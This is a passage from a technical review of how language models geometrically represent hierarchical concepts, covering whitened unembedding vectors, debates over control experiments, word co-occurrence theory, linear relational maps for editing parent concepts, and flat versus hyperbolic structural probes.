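The dot product of blegg with lant − blegg is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, as the theorem requires. Both blegg and blegg − rube are also perpendicular to lant − nant. Golechha and colleagues write blegg as the sum of its tokens, but the first relation holds only if blegg is their average, which also has the length given by Choe and colleagues' definition. The hierarchy is invented, so the model's training could not have put it there.

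A real vocabulary has many more tokens than dimensions, so whitening cannot make all the vectors exactly perpendicular. But the cosine between two random directions in n dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.022 for Gemma (n = 2,048). Golechha and colleagues therefore expect invented hierarchies to satisfy the theorem up to errors of about this size. They would count perpendicularity as evidence only if the measured values were clearly closer to zero than that.

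### Which controls are informative

Kiho Park, the first author of the original work, agreed in the comments under Golechha and Nandi's post that the first experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and pointed to a revised version with more. Golechha and Nandi acknowledged that the shuffling controls in the revision were much better.

One of the new controls replaced each concept's true parent with a randomly chosen concept. The cosine between child − parent and parent was far from zero, which Choe and colleagues took as a sign that high dimension alone does not explain their result. Lee and colleagues object in a footnote to their survey that this contrast is trivial. Let c be the child's vector and r the vector of an unrelated concept. In high dimensions c · r is about 0, so (c − r) · r is about −‖r‖². If c and r have equal lengths, the cosine is about −1/√2, or −0.71. Any unrelated parent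 would therefore give a cosine far from zero, whether or not true parents have anything to do with meaning.

The shuffled control is more informative, and it initially supported the critics because the cosine between the child's step and the parent was still close to 0. Choe and colleagues explain why in an appendix, using plain averages of random vectors. Suppose the parent's list has N words, including all n words of the child's list, as {dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist, diamond} includes {dog, sandwich, running}. Whitened random vectors in d dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another and have squared length close to d. Only the shared words contribute to the dot product of the two averages, which is n × d/(nN) = d/N. The parent's dot product with itself is N × d/N², also d/N. Subtracting one dot product from the other gives zero, so the child's step is perpendicular to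 the parent. The six-token example works for the same reason.

To remove this effect, Choe and colleagues drew a separate random 70% of the words for each concept. The child's sample then contains words that the parent's sample lacks. For plain averages of random vectors, the child's dot product with the parent remains d/N, but the parent's dot product with itself rises to d/(0.7N), so the two no longer cancel. The expected cosine is −0.3/√(r − 0.4), where r is the length of the parent's word list divided by the length of the child's. This is −0.24 for a parent with twice as many words as the child and −0.14 for one with five times as many. Choe and colleagues measured about −0.2 with shuffled vectors, roughly nine times the typical magnitude of 0.022 between random directions. With the real vectors, the cosine stayed close to 0.

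| Measurement | Real vectors | Shuffled vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Projection of held-out words on their concept | near 1 | near 0 |
| Cosine between sibling concepts | higher than for distant concepts | near 0 |
| Child's step against parent, all words | near 0 | near 0 |
| Child's step against parent, separate 70% samples | near 0 | about −0.2 |

Perpendicularity is therefore evidence only in the test with separate samples, where 1/√n is no longer the right baseline. If all animal words share a large common component, leaving out some of them hardly changes the average, and the effect that produces −0.2 becomes negligible. The cosine is then near 0 if mammals lie about as far along the animal direction as animals in general do. This is a real property of the trained vectors, but it adds little to the result from the held-out words.

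The similarity between siblings is better evidence of a hierarchy, because nested word lists do not produce it. In the six-token example, lant and nant are siblings and satisfy all the relations above, yet their cosine is exactly 0. When the vectors are shuffled, parents and children still resemble each other because they share words, but siblings no longer do. The similarity between siblings in the real vectors must therefore come from what the model learned about the words. Choe and colleagues present the match with WordNet as heat maps that readers must compare by eye, so it is more certain that the cosines follow the tree than how closely they follow it. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* attributes such structure to how often words appear near one another in text.

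### Joy, sadness and simplices

Park also disputed the result for emotions. Golechha and Nandi had plotted the joy words in the plane spanned by the vectors for sadness and for all emotions, without estimating a vector for joy. Using their word lists, Park found a cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness, about ten times the typical value for random directions. The two concepts are therefore somewhat similar, as one would expect of siblings under "emotion", rather than perpendicular or opposite.

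By email, Park and colleagues argued that joy and sadness should not be opposites under the causal inner product, because some contexts make both more likely. One such context is a sentence that begins "She was overcome with". The critics replied that they were still concerned about steering. They had argued in their post that one cannot steer in both directions if opposite concepts look perpendicular. The theory does allow steering in both directions, because it represents the contrast between two concepts by the difference of their vectors. Adding joy − sadness to a hidden state favours joy, and subtracting it favours sadness. But subtracting only the sadness vector should not be expected to produce joy. With a positive cosine between the two vectors, that edit would tend to make joy words slightly less likely too, relative to words unrelated to emotion.

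The claim about simplices is weaker. Any k points form a simplex unless they lie in a space of fewer than k − 1 dimensions, and in 2,048 dimensions a few random points almost never do. Choe and colleagues also define a category's polytope as the shape whose corners are its concept vectors, so finding one is not a discovery about the model. *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024), a poster on the paper's first version, presented the simplices as a main theorem, but the revised paper has them in an appendix.

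In the comments, Park defended a more specific prediction, that the words of each category cluster at its corner of the simplex. Park acknowledged that in practice the words are somewhat dispersed. This prediction does depend on meaning. A reader who repeated the experiment with random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary also found simplices, but the random categories lay closer to the centre than the animal categories.

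### One layer and one token at a time

The theory relies on the softmax formula, and the whitening relies on the unembedding vectors, so both apply only to the last layer. A hierarchy among the unembedding vectors does not show that the model uses one while it processes text. Choe and colleagues call the geometry of the inner layers an important open question.

The method also requires concepts that the model can express in a single token, and the 50-word minimum excludes the narrowest ones. It can compare mammals with birds, but most individual species appear only as words on a broader concept's list. WordNet is not a perfect tree because some concepts have several parents, and Choe and colleagues used one parent for each. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* uses a different linear method to study the middle layers and names that span several tokens.

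## Word statistics as a source of the hierarchy

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart (2026) trace the hierarchy in Gemma's unembedding vectors to word co-occurrence in ordinary text, where nouns that are close together in the WordNet tree tend to appear near one another. They prove that word vectors computed from such text separate the broad branches of the tree before the finer ones. They look for this pattern in vectors built from Wikipedia and in Gemma-2B.

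### From word counts to vectors

The theorems concern word2vec, a method from 2013 that gives each word a single vector based on the words that appear near it. Let P_i be the frequency of word i, and P_ij the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of i and j. If the two words were unrelated, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. The normalised co-occurrence

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

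is zero in that case and positive when the words appear together more often than chance. It always lies between −2 and 2.

Dhruva Karkada and others showed in 2025 that a word2vec-style model approximately finds the vectors whose dot products best match M. These vectors are built from the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector φ is a list of numbers, one per word, that M only rescales, so Mφ = λφ, where λ is the eigenvalue. A model with d dimensions keeps the eigenvectors with the d largest eigenvalues and gives word i the coordinate √λ φ(i) for each one. If the leading eigenvector has positive numbers for animals and negative ones for plants, the axis along which the word vectors spread out most separates animals from plants.

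### How co-occurrence falls with tree distance

The first assumption of the theory is

P_ij = P_i P_j [C(dist(i, j)) + ε_ij],

where dist(i, j) is the tree distance between the two words, C is some function of that distance, and ε_ij is the individual deviation of the pair. The theorems ignore ε, so M_ij becomes a function of distance alone, f(dist(i, j)). The second assumption is that f is positive and strictly decreasing.

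To check this, Nava and Wyart kept only the WordNet nouns in English Wikipedia, then counted pairs up to 16 places apart, weighting closer pairs more heavily. They sampled 5,000 pairs of nouns at each tree distance from 0 to 6. The average of M fell roughly exponentially with tree distance, and they fitted f(d) = 1.967 e^(−1.235d). The table converts this curve into how much more often than chance two words appear together.

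| Tree distance | Example | f | Frequency relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bird and bird | 1.967 | 120 times |
| 1 | animal and bird | 0.572 | 1.80 times |
| 2 | bird and fish | 0.166 | 1.18 times |
| 3 | plant and bird | 0.048 | 1.05 times |
| 4 | flower and bird | 0.014 | 1.01 times |

The effect is tiny beyond two edges, and the curve describes averages, so individual pairs can deviate widely from it. Nava and Wyart also considered whether the depth of the shared ancestor, rather than distance, explains the decline, since close words tend to share a more specific ancestor. The decline persisted among pairs whose lowest common ancestor was at the same depth.

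### Why broad splits come first

The theorems apply to a complete binary tree, in which every node above the lowest level has two children. By the first theorem, one can choose the eigenvectors of M so that each has one of two forms.

- A level pattern gives the same number to all nodes at the same depth. In symbols, v = Σ c_ℓ φ_ℓ, where φ_ℓ has length 1, is constant on level ℓ and is zero elsewhere.
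- A split pattern belongs to one branching node u. It is zero everywhere except below u, where it has opposite signs on the two sides. In symbols, v = Σ a_r ψ_{u,r}, where ψ_{u,r} has length 1 and contrasts the two sides of u among the nodes r levels below it.

The proof relies on symmetry, since swapping the two branches below u leaves all the distances in the tree unchanged. Any node outside those branches is therefore as far from a node in one branch as from its counterpart in the other. When M multiplies a split pattern at u, the contributions from the two branches cancel at every outside node, so the result is zero there. M can only mix a split pattern at u with other split patterns at u.

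The second theorem gives the order. The largest eigenvalue belongs to a level pattern with every c_ℓ positive, so all the words have the same sign. At each branching node, the leading split pattern has every a_r positive, which puts one whole branch on the positive side and the other on the negative side. Let λ(h) be the eigenvalue of this leading pattern at a node with h levels below it. In a tree with L levels below the root,

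λ(L) ≥ λ(L − 1) ≥ … ≥ λ(1).

The split at the root comes first, followed by the splits one level down. This order holds because the matrix for a short branch is the upper left corner of the matrix for a taller one, and adding rows and columns to a symmetric matrix cannot lower its largest eigenvalue.

The same order holds for any tree in which every node has the same fixed number of children. It may not hold for irregular trees such as WordNet, because swapping sibling branches of different sizes changes the distances. Nava and Wyart treat real taxonomies as imperfect versions of regular trees.

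### The organism tree worked out

Their example has organism at the root, plant and animal below it, flower and tree below plant, and bird and fish below animal. A split pattern at organism is a mixture of two parts:

- p = (animal − plant)/√2
- q = (bird + fish − flower − tree)/2

Here each word stands for the list with 1 at that word and 0 elsewhere. When M multiplies a mixture of p and q, the result is another mixture of p and q, given by this two-by-two block:

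| | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| **p** | f(0) − f(2) = 1.80 | √2(f(1) − f(3)) = 0.74 |
| **q** | √2(f(1) − f(3)) = 0.74 | f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4) = 2.11 |

The upper left entry, for instance, is the co-occurrence of animal with itself minus its co-occurrence with plant. The eigenvalues solve (1.80 − λ)(2.11 − λ) = 0.74², which gives 2.71 and 1.20. The eigenvector for 2.71 is 0.63p + 0.78q. Its entries are 0.45 for animal, 0.39 for bird and fish, −0.45 for plant, −0.39 for flower and tree, and zero for organism.

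The split between bird and fish has only one part, so its eigenvalue is f(0) − f(2) = 1.80, which is the upper left entry of the larger block. The leading eigenvalues are:

| Eigenvalue | What the eigenvector separates |
|---|---|
| 3.47 | nothing (all seven words are positive) |
| 2.71 | animal, bird and fish from plant, flower and tree |
| 1.80 | bird from fish |
| 1.80 | flower from tree |

The remaining three eigenvalues are 1.73, 1.20 and 1.06. Because the two splits at 1.80 share an eigenvalue, any mixture of them is also an eigenvector, such as one that separates bird and flower from fish and tree. The level pattern's eigenvalue of 1.73 is close enough to 1.80 that small irregularities in real text could mix it in as well. The eigenvalue for the split between animals and plants is much further from the others.

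All seven eigenvalues are positive, so seven vectors in flat space reproduce these co-occurrences exactly. Words 1, 2, 3 and 4 edges apart in the tree are then 1.67, 1.90, 1.96 and 1.98 apart in space. Distance in space increases with distance in the tree, but it hardly grows after the second edge. By the earlier definition, the distortion is 3.4, compared with 2 when each edge has its own perpendicular direction. Flat vectors can thus represent the whole hierarchy even when the distances between them match the tree distances poorly.

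The exponential curve produces no negative eigenvalues on a tree of any size, but the matrix M from real text has some, which no set of vectors in flat space can reproduce. Nava and Wyart discarded the part of M with negative eigenvalues and found that co-occurrence still declined with tree distance in the remainder.

### Tests on sampled trees

For a wider test, Nava and Wyart kept 11,735 WordNet nouns that are single tokens in Gemma and assigned each of them one sense. They gave each noun a single parent, skipping missing intermediate concepts. From this tree they sampled complete 15-node binary trees, with three levels below the root. Only 21 nouns, including "organism" and "cognition", could serve as roots, and they sampled up to 5,000 trees for each.

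For every sampled tree they computed the dot products among its 15 word vectors and compared the leading eigenvectors with those predicted from f. Since ties make individual eigenvectors unstable, they compared the spaces that the first k eigenvectors span:

g(k) = (1/k) ‖UᵀV‖²,

where U holds the first k observed eigenvectors, V the first k predicted ones, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. This equals 1 when the two spaces coincide and averages k/15 for random ones. To summarise each root, they added up g(k) − k/15 over all k, which gives at most 7.

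The word2vec vectors had 2,048 dimensions, the same number as Gemma's whitened unembedding vectors. In both sets, alignment was well above its level after the vectors were shuffled among all the words. It was also higher than in a stricter control that kept each tree's 15 vectors and shuffled only their positions within the tree. The result therefore depends on each word's position in the tree and cannot be explained by a general resemblance among the 15 words. It also held with a power law in place of the exponential curve, and without the whitening.

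With smaller trees of seven nodes, 144 roots were eligible, and alignment exceeded the stricter control for most but not all of them. The measure ignores the sizes of the eigenvalues, so it can show that the tree predicts the leading directions better than chance, but not how much of the variation among the words the tree accounts for.

Nava and Wyart also repeated the test for perpendicular concept directions on vectors built only from the fitted curve. With separate 70% samples of words, the step from parent to child was nearly perpendicular to the parent, as in Gemma, although the values were more scattered. This result requires concept vectors estimated from many words. For individual word vectors, (bird − animal) · animal is f(1) − f(0) = −1.39, far from zero. The near-perpendicularity that Park, Choe and colleagues derived from the requirements of editing can therefore arise without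 those requirements.

### Evidence that the statistics are the cause

These tests show that word statistics are enough to produce a hierarchy in word2vec, which has no other input. Gemma was trained to predict the next token, so the theorems don't cover it, and its match with the theory is a correlation.

*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) extended the idea to next-token training, replacing M with a table of which words ever follow which contexts. In a simplified model where each context's vector can vary freely, the trained vectors follow the main axes of this table. With a squared-error loss, the model learns an axis of strength σ after a time proportional to 1/σ, so it learns the strongest distinctions first.

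A small two-layer transformer trained on sentences of the form "The organism that grows roots is …" learned to distinguish animals from plants by the 20th pass through the data. It learned finer classes, such as "lives in water", between the 40th and 200th passes.

The analysis assumes at least as many dimensions as vocabulary words, but Gemma has far fewer dimensions. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also found that with more varied text, taken from children's stories and Wikipedia, single axes had no clear meaning. Recognisable categories appeared only when they combined the signs of five to seven axes, and most were grammatical, such as past-tense verbs. This finding is compatible with the results on WordNet trees, because Nava and Wyart computed eigenvectors among 15 related nouns at a time, but it means that the split between animals and plants may not be a leading direction of the whole vocabulary.

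Changing the statistics tests for a cause more directly. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, removed every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia counts and recomputed the vectors. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" also carry information about the time of year, and the 144 altered entries barely affect eigenvectors that depend on thousands of words. Since the circle comes from the statistics of many words, deleting the sentences that mention two related words together may not remove their relation from a model. Nava and Wyart did not try the equivalent deletion for a taxonomy.

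For full-sized language models, the available evidence links the geometry to counts from the models' own training data. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied factual relations such as country and capital in the open models OLMo and GPT-J. For each relation, they fitted one linear map from the subject's hidden state in a middle layer to the final hidden state that produces the answer. They scored each map by how often an edit based on it changed the answer as intended.

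The score correlated at 0.82 with how often subject and object appeared together in the training data, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone. Scores above 0.9 were typical once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in the larger OLMo model, and about 4,000 times in the smaller one. For stars and their constellations, which appeared together only about 21 times, the larger model answered 84% of the questions correctly but the linear map scored 44%. So a model can answer most questions about a relation correctly without representing it in this linear form. Merullo and colleagues did not alter the training data or test "is a kind of" relations. Their results therefore support the general link between co-occurrence and geometry more than the theory of hierarchies.

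The symmetry argument also has limits. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, generalised it to other families of words, including musical chords and the names of stars. They caution that many word families will have no such symmetry, and that applying theorems about word vectors to the hidden states of language models rests on an empirical assumption. The type of text also matters. The names of objects close together in the sky tended to appear together in four stargazing guides totalling 131,000 tokens, but not in 17 million tokens of Wikipedia.

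### Whether the model uses the hierarchy

Nava and Wyart conclude that the hierarchy in Gemma need not reflect a mechanism dedicated to hierarchies. Their results support this, because vectors that encode only average co-occurrence show the same coarse-to-fine order and nearly the same perpendicular steps. These patterns are therefore not evidence that a model has learned a special procedure for reasoning about categories.

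They go further and write that the organisation may be useful for function "but is not driven by it". But showing that word statistics suffice does not rule out that function also contributes. The two are also hard to separate in a language model, because next-token training rewards capturing these same statistics.

The model may still use the geometry even if it comes from word statistics. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, compared the middle layers of two Llama models with a survey in which people rated 360 words on 32 scales, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. They built a direction for each scale from ten pairs of opposites. When people's ratings on two scales were correlated, the directions for those scales had a high cosine similarity in the models.

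Kozlowski and Boutyline then steered a single word along one scale and asked the model to place it on another. Steering "piano" towards beautiful, for example, also made the model more likely to call it soft. The size of these side effects correlated with the cosine similarity between the two directions, but the effects were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the 3-billion one. So the angles between concepts can affect behaviour, whatever produces them. The study looked at associations rather than a taxonomy, and did not trace the angles to word counts.

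Nava and Wyart's evidence on taxonomies in the middle layers is thin. They repeated their alignment test at only one layer per model, layer 9 of Gemma-2B and layer 8 of Llama-3.2-1B, using just the word itself, such as "Animal" or "Cat", as input. Alignment remained above the shuffled controls but was much weaker than in the unembedding vectors. Context can change the geometry considerably. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, the circle of months became more regular from layer to layer. The weak alignment may therefore be due to the lack of context, or the middle layers may organise categories differently from the output layer.

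## Reading and changing hierarchy in the middle layers with linear maps

Nava and Wyart found only weak traces of taxonomies in the middle layers, but they gave their models single words without context. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Masaki Sakata and colleagues (2026) examined the hidden state of a name, which may span several tokens, while the model answered a question about what it belongs to. They tested whether a linear map can take a child, such as Osaka, to its parent, Japan, and whether running the map backwards gives directions that change the model's answer.

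### From Osaka to Japan and back

Suppose a model completes "Osaka is part of" with "Japan". Let s be the hidden state of the last token of "Osaka" at one layer, and o the hidden state of "Japan" at a later layer, averaged over its tokens if there are several. The model computes o from s by some complicated function F. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, approximated this function by its tangent. They calculated the Jacobian, a table of derivatives that records how much each coordinate of o changes when one nudges each coordinate of s. Averaging the Jacobians of several examples gives a matrix W, and averaging what remains gives a constant b, so that

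o ≈ Ws + b.

Sakata and colleagues used eight examples for each map. In Llama 3.1 8B, a hidden state has 4,096 entries, so W has 16.8 million entries. Eight pairs of vectors are far too few to determine that many entries by regression, but each example supplies a complete Jacobian. When Hernandez and colleagues tried regression with eight examples, the maps matched the model's answers less often than the Jacobian-based maps did.

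Such a map doesn't always exist. Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, and for 48% of them found maps that reproduced the model's answers for most subjects. The map from a company to its chief executive failed even on examples that the model answered correctly.

In *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023) inverted the linear map to get a direction for each parent. They calculated W†(o − b) for each of the parent's examples, where W† is a low-rank inverse of W, then averaged the results and scaled the average to length 1. An exact inverse would fail because it magnifies errors in the directions that W shrinks. For example, if W scales one direction by 2 and another by 0.01, the exact inverse multiplies the second by 100, so an error of 0.1 there becomes 10 and dominates the result. The low-rank inverse avoids this by keeping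 only the directions that W stretches most.

The result, v(Japan), is a direction in the space of child hidden states. To decode a child's parent, one takes the dot product of the child's hidden state with each candidate's direction and picks the largest. To move Paris from France to Germany, one edits the hidden state h of the last token of "Paris":

h′ = h + β‖h‖(v(Germany) − v(France)),

where β sets the strength. Chanin and colleagues make this edit at every layer, because the model would otherwise still draw on the unedited hidden states of earlier layers. An edit at every layer can't show at which layer the model uses the hierarchy.

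Sakata and colleagues added a separate map for each domain and each level of the tree, so the step from Osaka to Japan has a different map from the step from Japan to Eastern Asia.

### Tests on unseen branches

The five domains were locations, research topics, persons, organisations and organisms, and the four models ranged from 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers kept only the parent–child pairs that it got right in a multiple-choice question. For Llama 3.1 8B, this filter left about 90% of the places at the lowest level of the location tree but only 44% of the lowest-level research topics.

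They then split each tree just below the root. For locations, for example, they trained the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. The map therefore had to produce a direction for Japan without having trained on any Asian examples.

Sakata and colleagues compared the maps with two simpler linear methods. One uses the average hidden state of a parent's children as the parent's direction. The other is a support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier. An SVM can't predict categories missing from its training data, so they trained it on some of the test data. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the levels of each tree.

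| Domain | Accuracy: averaging | Accuracy: SVM | Accuracy: linear map | Edits: averaging | Edits: SVM | Edits: linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Research topics | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Persons | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Organisations | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Organisms | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.57 |

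The linear maps did best in every domain, despite the SVM's advantage. Some of their accuracy is due to chance, since the top level of each tree has at most six possible parents. The maps also made mistakes that are unexpected for a model that can answer correctly. One map correctly placed the dolphin among the cetaceans, but the map for the next level placed cetaceans among the fish.

An edit counts as successful if the new parent becomes more probable than the old one. One edit turned the baseball player Hank Aaron into a soccer player, but another failed to turn the basketball player LeBron James into a tennis player. Hernandez and colleagues had used a stricter test, which required the new answer to be the model's top prediction. An edit that only erased the old parent might pass the looser test about half the time, so the lead over the other two methods is more informative than the success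 rates.

### Research topics and the largest model

Research topics were the weakest domain for decoding in all four models, with accuracies from 0.51 to 0.66, and edits succeeded in at most 35% of cases. Work on other relations suggests a possible reason. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found that in OLMo-3-7B, a linear map from countries to their capitals matched the model's output 87.5% of the time, while a map from people to their fathers matched it only 7.5% of the time. They also estimated what the model was ready to output after a name and the neutral words "is known for". Linear maps worked better for relations whose answers were more prominent in this estimate, with a correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations.

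A linear map thus seems to work best when the answer is already prominent in the subject's hidden state. Babe Ruth is known as a baseball player, while a research topic may be less closely associated with its catalogue heading. But Rohweder and colleagues did not test research topics.

Edits also worked poorly in Qwen3 14B, the largest model. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the information behind this model's predictions may not be linear, but their additional results make this doubtful. Their main experiments used a multiple-choice prompt, while the additional ones used plain sentences such as "Babe Ruth is a baseball player". The table gives the success rates of edits in Qwen3 14B.

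| Prompt and method | Locations | Research topics | Persons | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, linear map | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Multiple choice, averaging | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Plain sentence, linear map | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Plain sentence, averaging | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

With plain sentences, the success rate for persons rose from 0.28 to 0.78. Averaging did slightly better than the linear map for locations and organisms with both prompts. Since averaging also adds one fixed direction per parent, Qwen3 14B must have usable linear directions that the Jacobian method does not find.

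Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) found similar problems with the Jacobian method in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*. They trained a linear probe to predict a model's answer to a question about a sentence, such as what tense it is in, from the hidden state of the sentence alone. The probe detected linear relations that the Jacobian method had missed, and its success depended on how they worded the question.

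Context also changes the hidden states themselves. For about 1,000 words, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, replaced a neutral prompt with one about, for example, the word's category, and measured how the word's hidden state moved. The hidden states moved in many directions, and the most common direction explained only 7 to 15% of the variation. A direction estimated with one prompt may therefore fit another prompt poorly.

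### Separate subspaces for separate domains

When Sakata and colleagues varied the number of directions that the low-rank inverse keeps, accuracy and editing success peaked at about 150 to 250 directions, in models with 3,072 to 5,120 dimensions. They conclude that the hierarchy occupies a subspace of roughly this size. The peak is only a rough measure of that size, because keeping more directions also lets in more of the noise that the low-rank inverse is meant to remove. Even 150 dimensions are more than enough to represent a tree in flat space, since Bansal and Benton needed only about 50 to embed all the WordNet nouns as well in flat space as in hyperbolic space.

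To find out whether domains share a subspace, Sakata and colleagues estimated a map in one domain and used it in another. Decoding accuracy remained fairly high for many pairs of domains, but edits worked much less often, and for some pairs almost never. They also compared the subspaces directly, taking for each map the r directions of the child's hidden state that most affect the output. They measured the overlap between two such sets using Nava and Wyart's formula for eigenvectors, which gives 1 for identical subspaces and would average about 0.04 for random ones with r = 160 in Llama 3.1 8B. The overlap was consistently lower between domains than within them.

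Decoding can therefore succeed with directions that have little influence on the model's answer. Decoding is also an easier test because it only requires ranking a list of known parents. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of other relations and required the right answer from the whole vocabulary. The maps worked only when the relations were closely related. For instance, a map from capital cities to countries shares the property "country of" with a map from foods to countries. Christ and colleagues concluded that the maps extract broad properties like this, not specific relations. If so, a map for locations may capture something like "place that contains this" instead of a general relation between child and parent.

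Even within a domain, there seems to be no single direction for moving up the tree. In an earlier paper in Japanese, *言語モデルに線形に内在する階層的概念* (坂田, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026), the same group estimated maps in Llama 3 8B at one level of the tree and used them at another. Decoding the top level worked well whichever level the map came from. Edits usually worked best with a map from the same level, and using another level's map hurt them more lower in the tree.

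All these maps go from child to parent. No function can go from parent to child, because a function gives only one output for each input and a parent such as Asia has many children. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) tested both directions with probes that classify pairs of words, such as "animal" and "dog", and found that language models represent the child-to-parent relation better than the parent-to-child one.

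### Whether the domains share a shape

Although the subspaces differ, Sakata and colleagues argue that the arrangement inside them is similar. When they plotted the parents' directions, those from the same branch, such as Africa or Asia, clustered together. Within a branch, the main axes of variation separated the levels. But each level has its own map, and vectors from different maps might separate by level even if the model did not represent depth.

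They also compared the shapes of these point clouds using persistent homology, which grows a ball around every point and records the radii at which clusters merge and loops appear or close. The records of two hierarchical domains differed by 1.88 on average, compared with 4.87 for a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text, such as film reviews.

The comparison is not a fair test of hierarchy because the hierarchical points were averaged directions of length 1 from the inverse maps, while the nouns were unprocessed hidden states. The processing alone could make the hierarchical domains resemble one another. A better control would put unrelated categories through the same procedure. The method also does not use the labels, so a match between two sets of points does not show that either is arranged as a tree.

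### Linear maps and curved surfaces

Sakata and colleagues compared their maps only with other linear methods, so they did not test whether a hyperbolic method would do better. Successful linear maps also do not rule out curvature, because many local linear maps can together fit a curved surface. For example, on a circle of radius 1, a point 10 degrees from where a tangent touches the circle is only 0.015 from that tangent, while a point 90 degrees away is at a distance of 1. No single line fits the whole circle closely, but eighteen tangents, each covering 20 degrees, do.

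*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) used this principle to describe hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. It divided the space into as many as 32,000 regions, each with a centre and ten directions of variation. Broad concepts often covered several neighbouring regions. Emotions, for example, had separate regions for happiness and surprise. Together, such flat regions can follow a curved structure.

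The same kind of curvature could be present here, since each domain and level has its own map. Separate maps are weaker evidence for the linear representation hypothesis than one direction that works everywhere, and less useful for safety probes that must handle unfamiliar topics. The maps do generalize somewhat within a domain, since those estimated on three continents also worked on two others. Sakata and colleagues used only the average Jacobian, but comparing the Jacobians of individual examples would measure how far the model's computation departs from linearity, because they would all be equal if F were exactly linear.

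A linear map between concepts can be perfect even when the concepts lie on a curve. On an idealised weekday circle, rotating by one seventh of a turn takes each day to the next. A rotation is linear, so a single matrix works for every day.

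## Hyperbolic probes compared with flat probes

In 2021, Chen and colleagues made the first direct comparison of flat and hyperbolic probes on a language model, using the grammatical trees of sentences rather than taxonomies of concepts. The hyperbolic probe recovered these trees from BERT more accurately than the flat one, and a 2026 study of a reasoning model reported a much larger gap. A probe's score also depends on its training loss, its nonlinearity and what it has to predict, so a better score alone is not evidence of a curved representation.

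### Reading a parse tree with a linear map

A dependency tree links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" links directly to "was", so they are one link apart in the tree. "Store" is right next to "was" in the sentence but four links away in the tree.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for these distances in hidden states. Their structural probe is a matrix B, the same for every sentence. If h_i and h_j are the hidden states of two words, the predicted tree distance is

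‖B(h_i − h_j)‖².

Training chooses B to bring these predictions as close as possible to the true tree distances in hand-parsed sentences. The tree of a new sentence is recovered by computing the predicted distance between every pair of words and finding the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance. The main score is the percentage of true links that appear in this spanning tree. A second version of the probe predicts a word's depth in the tree from the squared length ‖Bh‖².

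The probe found trees in BERT and in ELMo, an earlier language model, but not in baselines without syntax. Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* notes that squared distances worked considerably better in practice than ordinary ones, although both carry the same information about the tree. Since squared distance needs only one flat dimension per edge, a 64-dimensional probe has enough dimensions for the exact tree of any sentence of up to 65 words.

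Flat probes also work on newer models. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs*, fitted 64-dimensional probes to five models, from BERT to GPT-J-6B. The share of grammatical links the probes recovered fell steeply over the first few words of distance between the linked words, then levelled off. The usual distance between the linked words and the variety of head words explained most of the variation between grammatical relations. Links between clauses, such as the one between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven", were among the hardest to recover.

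In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied flat probes to a hierarchy outside grammar. They asked DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models to trace paths through small binary trees whose nodes were labelled with random numbers. A five-dimensional flat probe predicted the distances between nodes much better than it did after the researchers shuffled the nodes. Probes trained on trees of depth 1 and 2 also ranked distances well in trees of depth 3 and 4. Deleting the six dimensions found by the distance and depth probes reduced accuracy about as much as deleting the six main axes of variation in the model's reasoning.

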